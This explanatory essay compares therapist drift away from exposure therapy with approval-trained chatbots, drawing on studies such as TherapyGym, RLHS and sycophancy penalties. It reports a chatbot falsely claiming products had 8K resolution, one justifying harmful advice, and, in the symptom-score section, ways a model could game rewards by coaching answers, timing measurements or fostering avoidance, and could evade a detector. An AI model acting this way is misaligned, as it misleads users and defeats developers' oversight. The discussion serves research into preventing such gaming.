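A manual sets out what should happen at each stage of a therapy. In the panic example, it might specify when the therapist should introduce the fast-breathing exercise and how to respond if the client asks for reassurance first. Waller and Turner cite studies in which manual-based treatment cost less and worked better than unstructured treatment, particularly among less experienced therapists.

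But relatively few therapists use manuals. A 2000 survey by Addis and Krasnow found that therapists can believe a manual keeps them on track and still think it undermines "clinical creativity and artistry". Therapists who think manuals neglect the therapeutic alliance like manuals less, although manuals commonly cover it. In one study, therapists' negative attitudes to manuals predicted worse results from CBT. The attitudes may have affected the treatment, or therapists who were getting poor results may have blamed the manual.

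Waller and Turner recommend presenting manuals through case material and stressing how they help patients. They also point out that therapists need to read and use a manual, not just own one. Handing out manuals therefore doesn't show whether anyone did the exercise.

### Can therapists judge their own work?

The easiest check is to ask the therapist. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues asked mental health professionals to compare their skills with those of others in their profession (*An investigation of self-assessment bias in mental health providers*, 2012). A quarter put themselves at the 90th percentile, and the average rating was at the 80th. Waller and Turner cite a later survey with a similar result. People who believe they are much better than average have little reason to look for drift in their own work.

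Therapists can overrate their general skill and still report accurately what they did in a particular session, but the evidence on the accuracy of these reports is mixed. *Measurement training and feedback system for implementation of evidence-based treatment* describes the agreement between therapists' and observers' ratings of fidelity as modest to weak. But in *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, family therapists' total scores did not differ significantly from observers' scores across all sessions. The therapists overestimated their use of three techniques and underestimated their use of two, so their errors were not always in their own favor.

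Therapists may rate their own work more accurately when the questions are concrete. *Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers* compared ratings from these three groups in community drug treatment programmes. The groups agreed reasonably well on whether the therapist had used several basic strategies, but therapists and supervisors gave higher ratings than observers did for adherence and competence. A clinic worried about drift would probably learn more by asking therapists "Did she do the fast breathing?" than "How well did you deliver the exposure?".

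### Recordings, rating scales and supervisors

An independent rater with a recording doesn't have to rely on the therapist's account. For CBT, raters often use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which covers 11 skills, including setting an agenda, focusing on key thoughts and behaviour, and assigning homework. Each skill gets a score from 0 to 6. For agenda-setting, a therapist scores 0 for setting no agenda and 6 for agreeing on suitable problems with the patient, prioritising them and following the plan.

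*Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* describes a training programme in which clinicians had to score at least 40 out of 66 on a recorded session to pass. The raters practised on a standard set of recordings and met every month to rate a session together. Their reliability was 0.61 on 15 shared sessions, and they agreed 93% of the time on who had passed. Less coordinated raters may agree much less. When the Beck Institute asked a group of experienced clinicians to rate one session, their scores varied so widely that the institute studied the problem and revised the scale.

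Raters can drift too. *Measurement Training and Feedback System for Implementation of family-based services* notes that research teams hold regular meetings to prevent "coder drift", in which raters gradually change how they apply a scale. All this makes monitoring expensive. Waller and Turner think monitoring might have to continue throughout a therapist's career, because a therapist can show competence in training and drift afterwards.

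Supervision is the more common check. Waller and Turner say the limited research suggests that it helps therapists maintain their skills and confidence, although it isn't clear what supervisors should focus on. They also warn of supervisory drift, in which a supervisor challenges the therapist less in order to protect their relationship. For example, if the therapist in the panic example explains that the client wasn't ready, the supervisor might have doubts but agree to avoid discouraging the therapist, leaving them both feeling better even though the client still hasn't done the exercise.

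Waller and Turner support this idea with two 2012 studies in which supervisors rated therapists more highly than independent judges or the therapists themselves did. That fits supervisory drift but doesn't show that the supervisors were protecting a relationship. The supervisors may have remembered good work from other sessions, or relied on what the therapist told them.

*Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* studied lay therapists in Goa, India, over three stages of training and supervision. Experts rated the therapists' treatment-specific skills 0.33 points lower than the therapists rated their own in the first stage, and 0.49 points lower in the second. By the third, the gap was 0.20 points and no longer statistically significant. The therapists may have learned to judge themselves better. But some had complained of "too much criticism" from expert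 supervisors in the first stage, so the experts may also have become gentler. Only ratings from people who didn't know the therapists could show which explanation is right.

In *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, a peer who rated the sessions agreed with the expert on individual items more closely than the therapists or the patients' parents did. The study suggests that giving or receiving a treatment may make it harder to rate objectively. When an AI's response is rated with a thumbs-up button, the rating comes only from the person who received the response.

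### How TherapyGym rewards CBT skills

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on ratings of its therapy. The model practised on patients simulated by another small model, Gemma3-4B. Each patient had a written profile with a history, beliefs such as "I am undesirable", and habits for coping with distress. The researchers used software to expand 106 original profiles to 13,093. They told the simulated patients to be hesitant and slow to change.

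The model and the patient each wrote five messages per conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then read the whole conversation and scored it on the CTRS. It also checked for four safety violations: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty with everyday functioning.

To see whether these scores meant anything, Huang and colleagues had two CBT practitioners on their team rate 116 conversations. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.56 on average. On the 23 conversations that both practitioners rated, their scores correlated with each other at about 0.58, so the judge did nearly as well as a second clinician. The practitioners agreed poorly on two skills, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, so the researchers left these out of the reward. The formula was:

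reward = sum of (score ÷ 6) over the nine other skills − 0.1 × number of safety violations

A conversation that scores 3 on every skill and has one violation would receive 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4. Under this formula, raising one skill by one point adds about 0.17, which is more than the 0.1 deducted for ignoring a crisis. But the paper also describes the reward as a weighted average, in which case one violation would cancel out five such increases.

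The training method was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each patient, the model held four separate conversations, and the algorithm compared each reward with the average of the four. If the rewards were 4.0, 4.4, 4.4 and 4.8, the model's replies in the best conversation would become more probable and those in the worst less so. The main training run used 17,920 conversations and cost about $700, most of it for the judge.

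Unlike a thumbs-up for a single reply, the judge's score comes only at the end of the conversation, so a reply that upsets the patient at first can still earn a high reward if it leads to better therapy. But the conversation is only ten short messages long, much shorter than a session, let alone a course of treatment.

### What changed after the training

The two practitioners rated 20 conversations from before the training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. Skill scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Violations are the share of conversations with that fault, so lower is better.

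| Practitioners' ratings | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting an agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Focusing on key thoughts and behaviour | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| **Average of all nine skills** | **0.15** | **0.57** |
| Failing to address a crisis | 0.5 | 0.2 |
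| Failing to address impaired functioning | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Failing to address abuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Giving medical advice | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average of the four violations** | **0.38** | **0.20** |

If the two missing skills had scored the same as the others, the average of 0.57 would correspond to about 38 points out of 66, just short of the usual pass mark for a human therapist. After the training, the model was more structured and also came across as warmer and more understanding.

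Huang and colleagues give examples of conversations from before and after the training. In one from before, a patient was torn between trusting people and protecting themselves. Each time the patient found an idea too exposing, such as talking to someone called Ivan or writing their feelings down, the model moved on to something gentler. It told the patient "You don't have to talk to Ivan right now", then suggested breathing, then simple grounding.

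In a conversation after the training, another patient was anxious about intimacy and said that even small steps felt terrifying, but was willing to try. The model proposed a "micro-trust experiment", such as writing down one observation a day. The untrained model had repeatedly withdrawn the task when the first patient was uncomfortable, much as in the accommodation cycle, whereas the trained model kept a task in place. However, the second patient was more willing, and writing down one observation a day is a mild challenge.

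The researchers' comments on these examples are sometimes generous. They credit the trained model with checking what the patient wanted from the session, even though it hadn't asked the patient anything and had instead offered to "break this down" and give "some perspective and support".

### Does a better score mean less drift?

The experiment shows that changing the reward can make a model use CBT skills much more often, and the improvement doesn't seem to depend on one judge. An outside clinician rated ten conversations from each version, and the average score was 0.19 for the original model and 0.69 for the trained one. Judges from two other AI companies also preferred the trained model. The trained model did better with two kinds of simulated patient it hadn't practised on, and it improved on the two skills that the reward left out.

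The model scored low at first partly because it wasn't using skills it already had. Its original instructions were only two sentences long, telling it to be a professional CBT therapist and to be "colloquial and concise". When Huang and colleagues improved the instructions without changing the model's weights, its average score from the judge rose from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 after GRPO. Leaving skills unused resembles drift, but nobody tested whether earlier training on approval had caused it, and the model may simply have needed clearer instructions.

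Training on a rating scale also creates a new risk, because a model can learn to raise its score without improving the therapy. The researchers tested a crude version of this by adding CBT phrases to replies in 320 conversations. The judge's average score hardly changed, from 0.232 to 0.228. They acknowledge that a model could still exploit the judge in subtler ways.

A copy trained without the safety penalty had a more worrying problem. Its skill score rose to 0.53, but according to the judge it failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 60% before training and 10% when trained with the penalty. A model can become much better at the skills on the scale while neglecting something the scale doesn't cover.

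Like a therapist, a model could neglect the exercise for panic disorder and still get a good total score. Developers who want to protect a particular step would do better to reward it separately.

Assigning homework remained the model's weakest skill, although the reward included it. The untrained model almost never assigned any, which left GRPO few good examples to reinforce. But the untrained model had rarely set an agenda either, and training improved that skill more, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Better instructions raised the judge's score for homework to 0.34, twice GRPO's score, so combining the two methods might help.

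No real patients took part, and nobody measured whether anyone got better. This matters more because the link between adherence and outcome is weak and disputed even for human therapists. The training also entirely replaced the reward for user approval. Most companies would want to keep some reward for satisfying users, so a more realistic test would combine the two rewards and measure how much weight approval can have before the model starts withdrawing tasks again.

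### Lenient supervisors and lenient judges

A judge can rank conversations well and still be too lenient, because adding a point to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on transcripts of real CBT sessions for people with serious mental illness. Two expert supervisors had rated 30 of the sessions on 60 yes-or-no items, such as whether the therapist reviewed the previous week's homework. Both supervisors rated ten of these sessions, and their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' preferred model set-up agreed with the experts at 0.46.

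Two of the three models gave therapists too much credit. The researchers used the expert ratings to estimate how far each model's average was off. The size of the error for the larger of the two lenient models, Gemma4-26B, depended on how it made its decision:

- When it gave its rating first and justified it afterwards, it overestimated the share of items that therapists had met by 24 to 28 percentage points.
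- When it had to find evidence in the transcript before deciding, the error fell to about 15 points.
- When a second copy of the model criticised the ratings and it then revised them, the error was 8 to 12 points.

The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, was off by only about one point on average when it looked for evidence first and rated one category of skills at a time.

These judges had no relationship with the therapists to protect, yet they made the same kind of error as human supervisors. So overrating alone is weak evidence that supervisors fear upsetting anyone. The results also suggest that human supervisors might overrate less if they had to find the point in the recording where the client did the exercise before giving a rating.

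In training, a judge that is slightly too lenient toward one kind of conversation could do more damage than one that is much too lenient toward all of them. GRPO compares conversations with the same patient, so adding half a point to every reward would change nothing. But suppose a conversation that includes the exercise deserves 4.8 and one that postpones it deserves 4.4. If the judge adds 0.5 only to the second, because it reads as kinder, the second scores higher and the model learns to postpone the exercise.

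TherapyGym's judge was strict about crises. It reported 31 failures where the practitioners saw none and missed 5 of the 26 they did see. Its weights stayed fixed during training, so its standards could not loosen over time, as a supervisor's might after growing fond of a trainee. But the model being trained changed over thousands of conversations, and any fault the judge regularly overlooked could become more common. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned from borderline replies when a judge removed only the clearly harmful ones.

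Developers could have clinicians check samples of high-scoring conversations, especially those in which the patient stayed comfortable throughout. Pillai and colleagues likewise intend their system to assist supervisors, not replace them. Their judge rated sessions from another trial, in which one therapist delivered both CBT and supportive contact, and scored the CBT sessions significantly higher on four of five CBT skills. But supportive contact differs from CBT far more than a session with one postponed exercise does. On items about guided discovery, the judge did little better than chance.

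### Written principles for models

The closest thing a chatbot has to a treatment manual is a document describing how it should behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The previous version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

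Teaching a model the reasons behind a treatment can help where a simple rule would give bad advice. A model following a rule to comfort anyone who is frightened would soothe a client with panic disorder, but one following a rule against reassurance would be cruel to someone whose father had just died. A model that had learned why reassurance can keep panic going might treat the two people differently. Waller and Turner want therapists to apply protocols with the same flexibility.

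Explanations may also matter for people because therapists can reject a manual they think will make their work mechanical, and a good explanation might persuade them to use it. A model doesn't have professional pride to overcome in the same way. However, it may have been trained on both approval and the principles, which can conflict. It might then explain correctly why reassurance is unhelpful and still give it, like a therapist who owns the manual but doesn't follow it.

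Reasons also leave more room for excuses than firm rules do. When therapists depart from protocol, they tend to attribute it to the patient, and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A model could use a principle about caring for people to justify postponing the exercise every time. A firm rule, such as "do not drop an agreed exercise only because the user is anxious", is harder to reinterpret, but it would be wrong for a client who has chest pain unlike any of her previous attacks.

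Researchers could compare these approaches by training copies of one model on the same user ratings. One copy would also learn a list of rules about therapy, another would learn the reasons behind them, and a third would learn neither. Clinicians would count how often each copy still supported an agreed exercise. The test would need to include cases where postponing the exercise was right, because otherwise a model that always supported it would get a perfect score.

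## Can feedback on later outcomes prevent drift?

A therapist can score well on a rating scale while the client stays as ill as before. Waller and Turner therefore want services to track whether each therapist's clients get better, as well as checking competence and adherence. Other researchers have called tracking outcomes "problematic", because clients respond differently to the same treatment and a small set of results can mislead. Waller and Turner reply that drift should be judged by comparing a therapist's current results with the same therapist's earlier ones. If a therapist's clients with panic disorder used to recover and now mostly don't, that is a reason to find out what has changed in the sessions.

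### How routine outcome monitoring works

Clinics usually call this kind of tracking routine outcome monitoring, or progress feedback. In the more advanced systems that de Jong, Douglas and Wolpert (2025) describe in *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes*, it would go roughly like this for the client with panic disorder:

1. She fills in a short symptom scale at each session.
2. Software compares her score with the range it would expect at that point, based on the progress of earlier patients.
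3. If her symptoms are significantly worse than expected, the software alerts the therapist that she is "not on track".
4. The therapist looks for the obstacle, sometimes with extra questionnaires about things like motivation or the alliance, and changes the plan.

If her score has barely moved in five weeks, the alert might help the therapist notice that they have postponed the fast-breathing exercise three times. Therapists often miss such cases without help. The review describes a 2005 study in which clinicians identified 3 of 550 patients as likely to get worse, but 40 of the 550 did.

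But a symptom score doesn't show what is missing from the treatment. A therapist who believes exposure is dangerous could take a poor score as proof that the client is fragile and offer her more breathing practice. The review also describes a study in which patients who reported using their CBT skills more had better outcomes. A system would catch drift better if it asked the client whether she had done the exercise as well as how she felt.

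### How much monitoring helps

*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration, and deterioration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Symptoms improved slightly more when treatment included feedback (d = 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). At this effect size, the average patient in the feedback group did better than about 56% of the comparison group. Dropout was 20.9% with feedback and 24.5% without it, or about one fewer dropout for every 28 patients. Only four studies followed patients up after treatment, and they showed no clear lasting benefit.

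A 2023 meta-analysis, listed in the 2025 review, found almost the same overall effect (0.14) and a larger one for patients who were not on track (0.29). The effect seems to depend on what the therapist receives along with the alert. In the 2021 analysis, the effect for patients who were not on track was 0.36 when therapists also got tools for finding the problem, 0.12 when they saw only the expected progress, and 0.04 when they saw only raw scores.

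Feedback can't help if therapists ignore it. In a 2012 trial cited by both Waller and Turner and the 2021 meta-analysis, only half the therapists actively used the reports, and only their patients benefited. Because therapists chose whether to use the reports, those who did may also have been better in other ways. In another trial, a third of clinicians never opened a report. *Process and Implementation Elements of Measurement Feedback Systems*, a systematic review, found 12 studies that gave no information on how therapists used the feedback and nine more that had no procedure for checking. The average effect may therefore understate what feedback can do when therapists act on it. But the meta-analysis doesn't cover whether therapists returned to techniques they had been avoiding, so it is not direct evidence about drift.

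A language model trained on outcomes can't ignore the feedback, as a therapist can by leaving a report unopened. Developers also have far more users than any therapist has clients, so small samples should be less of a problem. But developers would first have to turn an outcome into a reward.

### Letting raters see what happened next

In ordinary RLHF, raters have to guess how things will turn out, and the reply itself can influence the guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

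In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by showing the rater a simulated outcome first. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The two kinds of feedback estimate different things:

- immediate rating ≈ the expected value of the outcome, given what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight rating ≈ the expected value of the outcome, according to a simulator that has not read the conversation

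The main test used a shopping chatbot. In each scenario, the chatbot could see the details of three products, but the customer could not see them and had to ask. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The customer then bought one of the products or nothing. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. One copy of the chatbot learned from choices made right after the buying decision, and another from choices made once the customer knew whether the product met the requirement.

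The researchers also scored how useful the advice was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,200 would score 0.8.

With immediate feedback, a small Llama 2 model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its usefulness fell to −0.71. In one example, it told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but usefulness was higher, at 0.18.

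Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try a Llama 3 model trained in each way.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people liked the two chatbots about equally. A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second one, although it gave much better advice.

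Real users can also change their minds later. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When their trust in the advice changed, it usually fell, and they said this was because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. The sample is tiny, and nobody used the ratings to train a model. The extension also can't detect whether someone acted on the chatbot's advice.

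### Why panic is harder than shopping

A customer can find out whether a television has 8K resolution as soon as it arrives, but for the client with panic disorder, the first consequences are misleading. She has a calm evening if the chatbot helps her postpone the exercise, but may end up shaken and tired if it encourages her to go through with it. A rater who saw only the next day might be even more confident than before in preferring the breathing.

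Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as raters see further ahead. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before, the days that a rater hasn't seen after N days can account for at most this share of the largest possible difference between two outcomes:

unseen share = γ^(N + 1)

With γ = 0.95, the unseen share is 66% after a week and about 4% after 60 days. How long to wait depends on the problem, and the benefits of exposure may take weeks to appear.

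Even a long wait might not correct the client's judgement if she believes the breathing saved her. To see the mistake, she would need to know what would have happened if she had done the exercise. Unlike a real follow-up, a simulator can show a rater what happens both with and without the exercise.

The delay also makes it hard to work out which reply helped. The client may have exchanged hundreds of messages with the chatbot before she takes the stairs again. *Position* recommends that developers offer an optional mode trained for outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards goals, and it calls this difficulty a credit-assignment problem. If one firmer reply raised a user's chance of recovery from 40% to 42%, developers would need about 9,500 users who received it and 9,500 who didn't for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need only about 130 comparisons for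 the same chance of detecting that raters prefer a soothing reply 62% of the time.

*Position* warns that training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement or how helpful a reply seems. *When Clients Stop Following* shows how this could happen in counselling. It trains a counsellor model with one reward for improving a simulated client's emotional state and another for moving through the stages of counselling. The second reward is larger when the client feels good. In the panic example, such a model might receive more reward by waiting until the client was calm, although a penalty for departing from the counselling process could offset this.

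Developers could avoid some of these problems by comparing whole versions of a model instead of single replies. They might randomly assign each user to one version for two months and then measure how the users were doing. Without random assignment, developers could easily credit the model with improvements that had other causes. The client might have started medication, or her therapist might have done the exercise with her. People also tend to ask for help when they feel worst, so many would improve after any reply.

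Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of users who leave. Suppose 100 users get a firm version and 100 get a soothing one. Forty leave the firm version in the first week, and 45 of the remaining 60 improve, or 75%. Ten leave the soothing version, and 54 of the remaining 90 improve, or 60%. The firm version looks better among those who stayed, but if none of those who left improved, the soothing version helped more people overall, 54 compared with 45. A model rewarded only for the users who stayed could learn to drive away those who are hardest to help. But some people leave because they have recovered, so developers can't count everyone who leaves as a failure.

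They would have to contact people who had left, which raises privacy concerns. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension keeps browsing history on the user's computer. At the second rating, it requests permission to share the history from between the conversation and the later event. Following someone through panic treatment would mean linking months of health information to private conversations. Many people would reasonably refuse, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. Even willing users can misjudge or misreport their symptoms.

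### Can a simulator predict recovery?

Simulating outcomes avoids the wait and the privacy problem, and no real person suffers the results of bad advice. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful because the chatbot can't make its predictions more favorable. They tested this by having the small chatbot model simulate the outcomes itself. Usefulness was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated them and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

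But that result comes from shopping, where the simulator mostly had to work out whether a product met a stated requirement. Predicting how a frightened person will be in three months is much harder. The simulator's errors may also favour one kind of advice. If it has learned from its training text that slow breathing cures panic, it will predict good results whenever the client does the breathing, and the chatbot will learn to recommend it. Hiding the conversation from the simulator wouldn't help, because it would still base its prediction on the client doing the breathing.

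*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that current simulated clients also disclose too readily, accept new ways of seeing their problems without resistance, and resolve core issues in a single session. If every simulated client does the exercise as soon as the chatbot suggests it, training will reward a harsh reply as much as a kind and patient one. The paper's own simulated clients reveal some memories only once they trust the therapist enough. That should make conversations more realistic, but a developer would still need to check the simulator's long-term predictions against what happens to real patients.

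### How a model could game a symptom score

Symptom scores can improve more than symptoms do, even in ordinary clinics. In de Jong and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis, the effect of feedback was 0.19 in studies that measured the outcome with the same scale they used for feedback, but 0.08 in studies that also used a separate measure. For one widely used system, the effect was 0.35 on its own scale and 0.15 on other scales in the same studies. That scale may be more sensitive to change. According to the 2025 review, patients who fill in the same scale repeatedly may also give the answers they think their therapist wants.

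Therapists don't normally practise thousands of ways to raise a score, whereas a model in training might. If developers rewarded a chatbot for lower panic scores, it could learn to:

- **Coach the answers:** It could tell the client how far she has come just before she fills in the scale, or teach her that an attack she got through calmly doesn't count.
- **Choose the moment:** If it controlled when she filled in the scale, it could ask after a quiet weekend, not on the day she had to take a crowded train.
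- **Encourage avoidance:** It could help her arrange her life so that she never climbs stairs or takes the train. She might then truthfully report fewer attacks, although her life had become smaller.

The third strategy is the most worrying because it works without false answers and could look like kindness. It is also what exposure therapy is meant to undo. A better scale would measure what the client can do as well as how often she panics, though a model could learn to coach her answers on that too.

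Developers could make the scores harder to game by having someone other than the chatbot collect them, at times the chatbot can't predict. They could also use a second measure that isn't part of the reward, such as an interview with a clinician who doesn't know which version of the model the client used. If the rewarded score kept improving while the interviews showed no change, the model would probably be learning to influence the score instead of treating the panic.

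## Can the avoidance of discomfort be trained away directly?

A therapist who has drifted already knows how to run the panic exercise, so explaining it again may not change much. Waller and Turner suggested that clinicians use CBT on themselves, starting with research findings and patients' stories that contradict the clinician's fears about exposure. The clinician would then test those fears in sessions and practise exposure without safety behaviours such as calming the client. Waller and Turner said that remedies like these still needed testing, and other researchers have tested parts of the approach.

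### What courses on exposure change

*A Meta-analysis of the Effects of Training Clinicians in Exposure Therapy* (Trivasse, Webb and Waller, 2020) pooled 15 studies of courses for clinicians. Most of the courses tried to correct negative beliefs as well as teach the technique. An earlier version of the analysis, with 14 studies, is in Trivasse's thesis, *Investigating the use of training and implementation intentions to tackle therapist drift* (2019). The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

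| Outcome | 2019 thesis | 2020 paper | 95% confidence interval (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of exposure | 1.05 | 1.18 | 0.10 to 2.25 |
| Attitudes to exposure | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.56 to 1.12 |
| Confidence in delivering it | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.08 to 1.35 |
| Intention to use it | 0.53 | 0.41 | −0.29 to 1.10 |
| Use or quality of delivery | −0.02 | 0.35 | −0.08 to 0.79 |

Courses clearly improve attitudes, but whether they change delivery is uncertain. The thesis found no effect on delivery. The later estimate is higher, but its interval includes zero, and the gap between the two versions shows how much the result depends on which studies and measures are included.

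Study design also made a big difference. Studies that compared the same therapists before and after a course found a large average effect on delivery (1.07), while those that compared separate groups found almost none (0.06). Therapists who sign up for a course on exposure may already be planning to use it, which would inflate the first figure. But many of the comparison groups also had some exposure training, which would shrink the second. For instance, *Targeting therapists experiential avoidance during exposure delivery* (Kaye, 2018) compared a standard exposure workshop with the same workshop plus techniques aimed at therapists' avoidance of their own anxiety, so it could only show what the extra techniques added.

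In Farrell and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing people's beliefs did change how they delivered exposure. But the participants had to run a session straight after their training, while a therapist back at work can keep putting exposure off.

Trivasse and colleagues therefore recommend adding if-then plans, in which therapists decide in advance what they will do in a particular situation. Trivasse tested such plans with 84 therapists who used CBT for eating disorders, which calls for weighing patients. One group received information about why weighing matters and a sheet for making if-then plans to do it. Afterwards, this group weighed significantly more patients than the control group did, although neither group had changed significantly over time. Trivasse suggests that the plans may protect against drift. This would fit the result if the control group had begun weighing slightly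 fewer patients, but the result could also reflect small differences between the groups from the start.

A developer could easily copy an if-then plan into a model's instructions, such as "If a user asks for reassurance just before an agreed exercise, acknowledge the fear and return to the exercise." But an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the old habit could return in any product without that instruction.

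### Giving therapists exposure

Frank (2020), in *Dissemination of Exposure-Based Treatment for Anxiety*, randomly assigned 28 therapists to an ordinary one-day workshop on exposure or to one in which they underwent exposure themselves, using tarantulas. Both groups improved in knowledge, attitudes and confidence. A month later, the therapists who had undergone exposure had increased their use of it with clients significantly more than the other group.

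According to Becker-Haimes and colleagues, therapists who started with more anxiety were the most likely to say the practice helped, because they learned what it was like to be the patient. The training seems to have changed what therapists did, which is encouraging. But the trial was very small, and therapists reported their own use of exposure. Even if they did more exposures, they may still have been softening them.

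A newer trial by Kemp, Rosen and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Therapist Training in the Delivery of Exposure Therapy*, gave 41 clinicians a four-hour workshop and then two hours of practice with a virtual patient. The patient voiced distress during tasks that ranged from looking at a shoe to touching it to their face. Every 45 seconds, the clinician chose whether to make the task harder, make it easier or carry on. Afterwards, the program gave feedback on each decision.

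Average scores on a 0-to-84 scale of negative beliefs about exposure fell from about 30 to 21 after the workshop, then to between 16 and 17 after the practice. They were slightly lower still a month later. Knowledge did not improve during the practice, so the change in beliefs during that time probably didn't come from learning more facts. However, all the clinicians did the practice, half with a headset and half on a laptop, so there was no group without it for comparison. The trial also didn't measure how the clinicians treated real clients.

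### Testing what the reward model expects

In Waller and Turner's example of a behavioural experiment, a therapist pushes a patient to change and then checks the prediction that the patient will value the alliance less. A reward model similarly predicts people's approval whenever it scores a reply that nobody has rated. Developers could look for firm replies with low scores, ask people partway through exposure therapy to rate them, and retrain the reward model on those ratings.

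This match is fairly close, but the new ratings help only if the reward model wrongly predicted that people in treatment would dislike the firm replies. If they do dislike them, developers will need to change what they reward.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward for prompts in which the user is mistaken:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ × A(y)

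A(y) is 1 if the reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common is:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average weight, exp(β × r), of agreeing replies under the base policy, and m₀ is the same average for correcting replies. The same formula works for comfort if A(y) is 1 for comforting replies.

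In the earlier example, the base policy comforted the client with panic disorder in 60% of its replies, and every comforting reply earned 0.5 more reward than every challenging one. The ratio m₁ / m₀ is then exp(0.5 × β), so the penalty is 0.5 for any β. Training at β = 2 without the penalty raised the share of comforting replies to 80%. The penalty makes both kinds of reply earn the same reward, so training leaves the share at 60%.

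The necessary penalty can differ from the gap in average reward. Suppose again that one in 20 challenging replies is so well put that it scores 2, the other challenging replies score 0, and comforting replies score 0.5. The average gap is 0.4, but the necessary penalty is only 0.22 at β = 1. At β = 2 no penalty is needed, because the excellent replies already make comforting ones rarer.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all those that don't increase agreement. The model can therefore still learn other things from the reward, such as clear writing. But the correction only returns the share to its starting level. If the base policy already comforts people too often, perhaps because of the example conversations it learned from, the corrected model will too. Lowering the share to 30% at β = 2 would take a penalty of about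 1.13.

Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would take a great deal of work, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single, less precise penalty for all prompts with a mistaken user. Suppose that on some prompts a challenging reply scores 0.5 higher than a comforting one before any penalty. Training at β = 2 without a penalty would lower the share of comforting replies on those prompts from 60% to 36%, and adding a general penalty of 0.5 would lower it to 17%.

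They did not test their correction by training a model, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when using the adjusted reward to pick the best of several replies. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

The match with therapists is loose, because a penalty doesn't correct a belief or give the model practice at anything. It is more like arranging a therapist's work so that softening the exercise no longer brings relief, which would be hard to do with a person.

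### What the detector misses

The penalty needs a detector to recognise the unwanted replies during training. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model as a judge, training a small classifier, or reading the signal from the model's activations. They warn that people often only imply their views, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

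A few missed replies can undo much of the correction. In the example with β = 2 and a penalty of 0.5, suppose the detector misses one in five comforting replies. The missed replies start as 12% of all replies and keep their full reward, so training raises their share to 27%. The overall share of comforting replies rises to 67%. At β = 4 it would reach 77%, and about half of all replies would be comforting ones that the detector missed.

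A reply that the detector misses might praise the exercise, explain why it works, and then suggest waiting until the client feels ready. A developer who checked the trained model with the same detector would conclude that the penalty had worked.

### Teaching disagreement with examples

Developers can also train a model on synthetic conversations in which it corrects a mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues list this among the existing approaches to sycophancy. A good set would also include users who are right, since a model trained only on corrections might learn to always disagree.

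Training on examples is the closest match to teaching therapists with case material. Its advantage is that it directly makes similar replies more probable, whereas a therapist can learn from a case and then do nothing about it.

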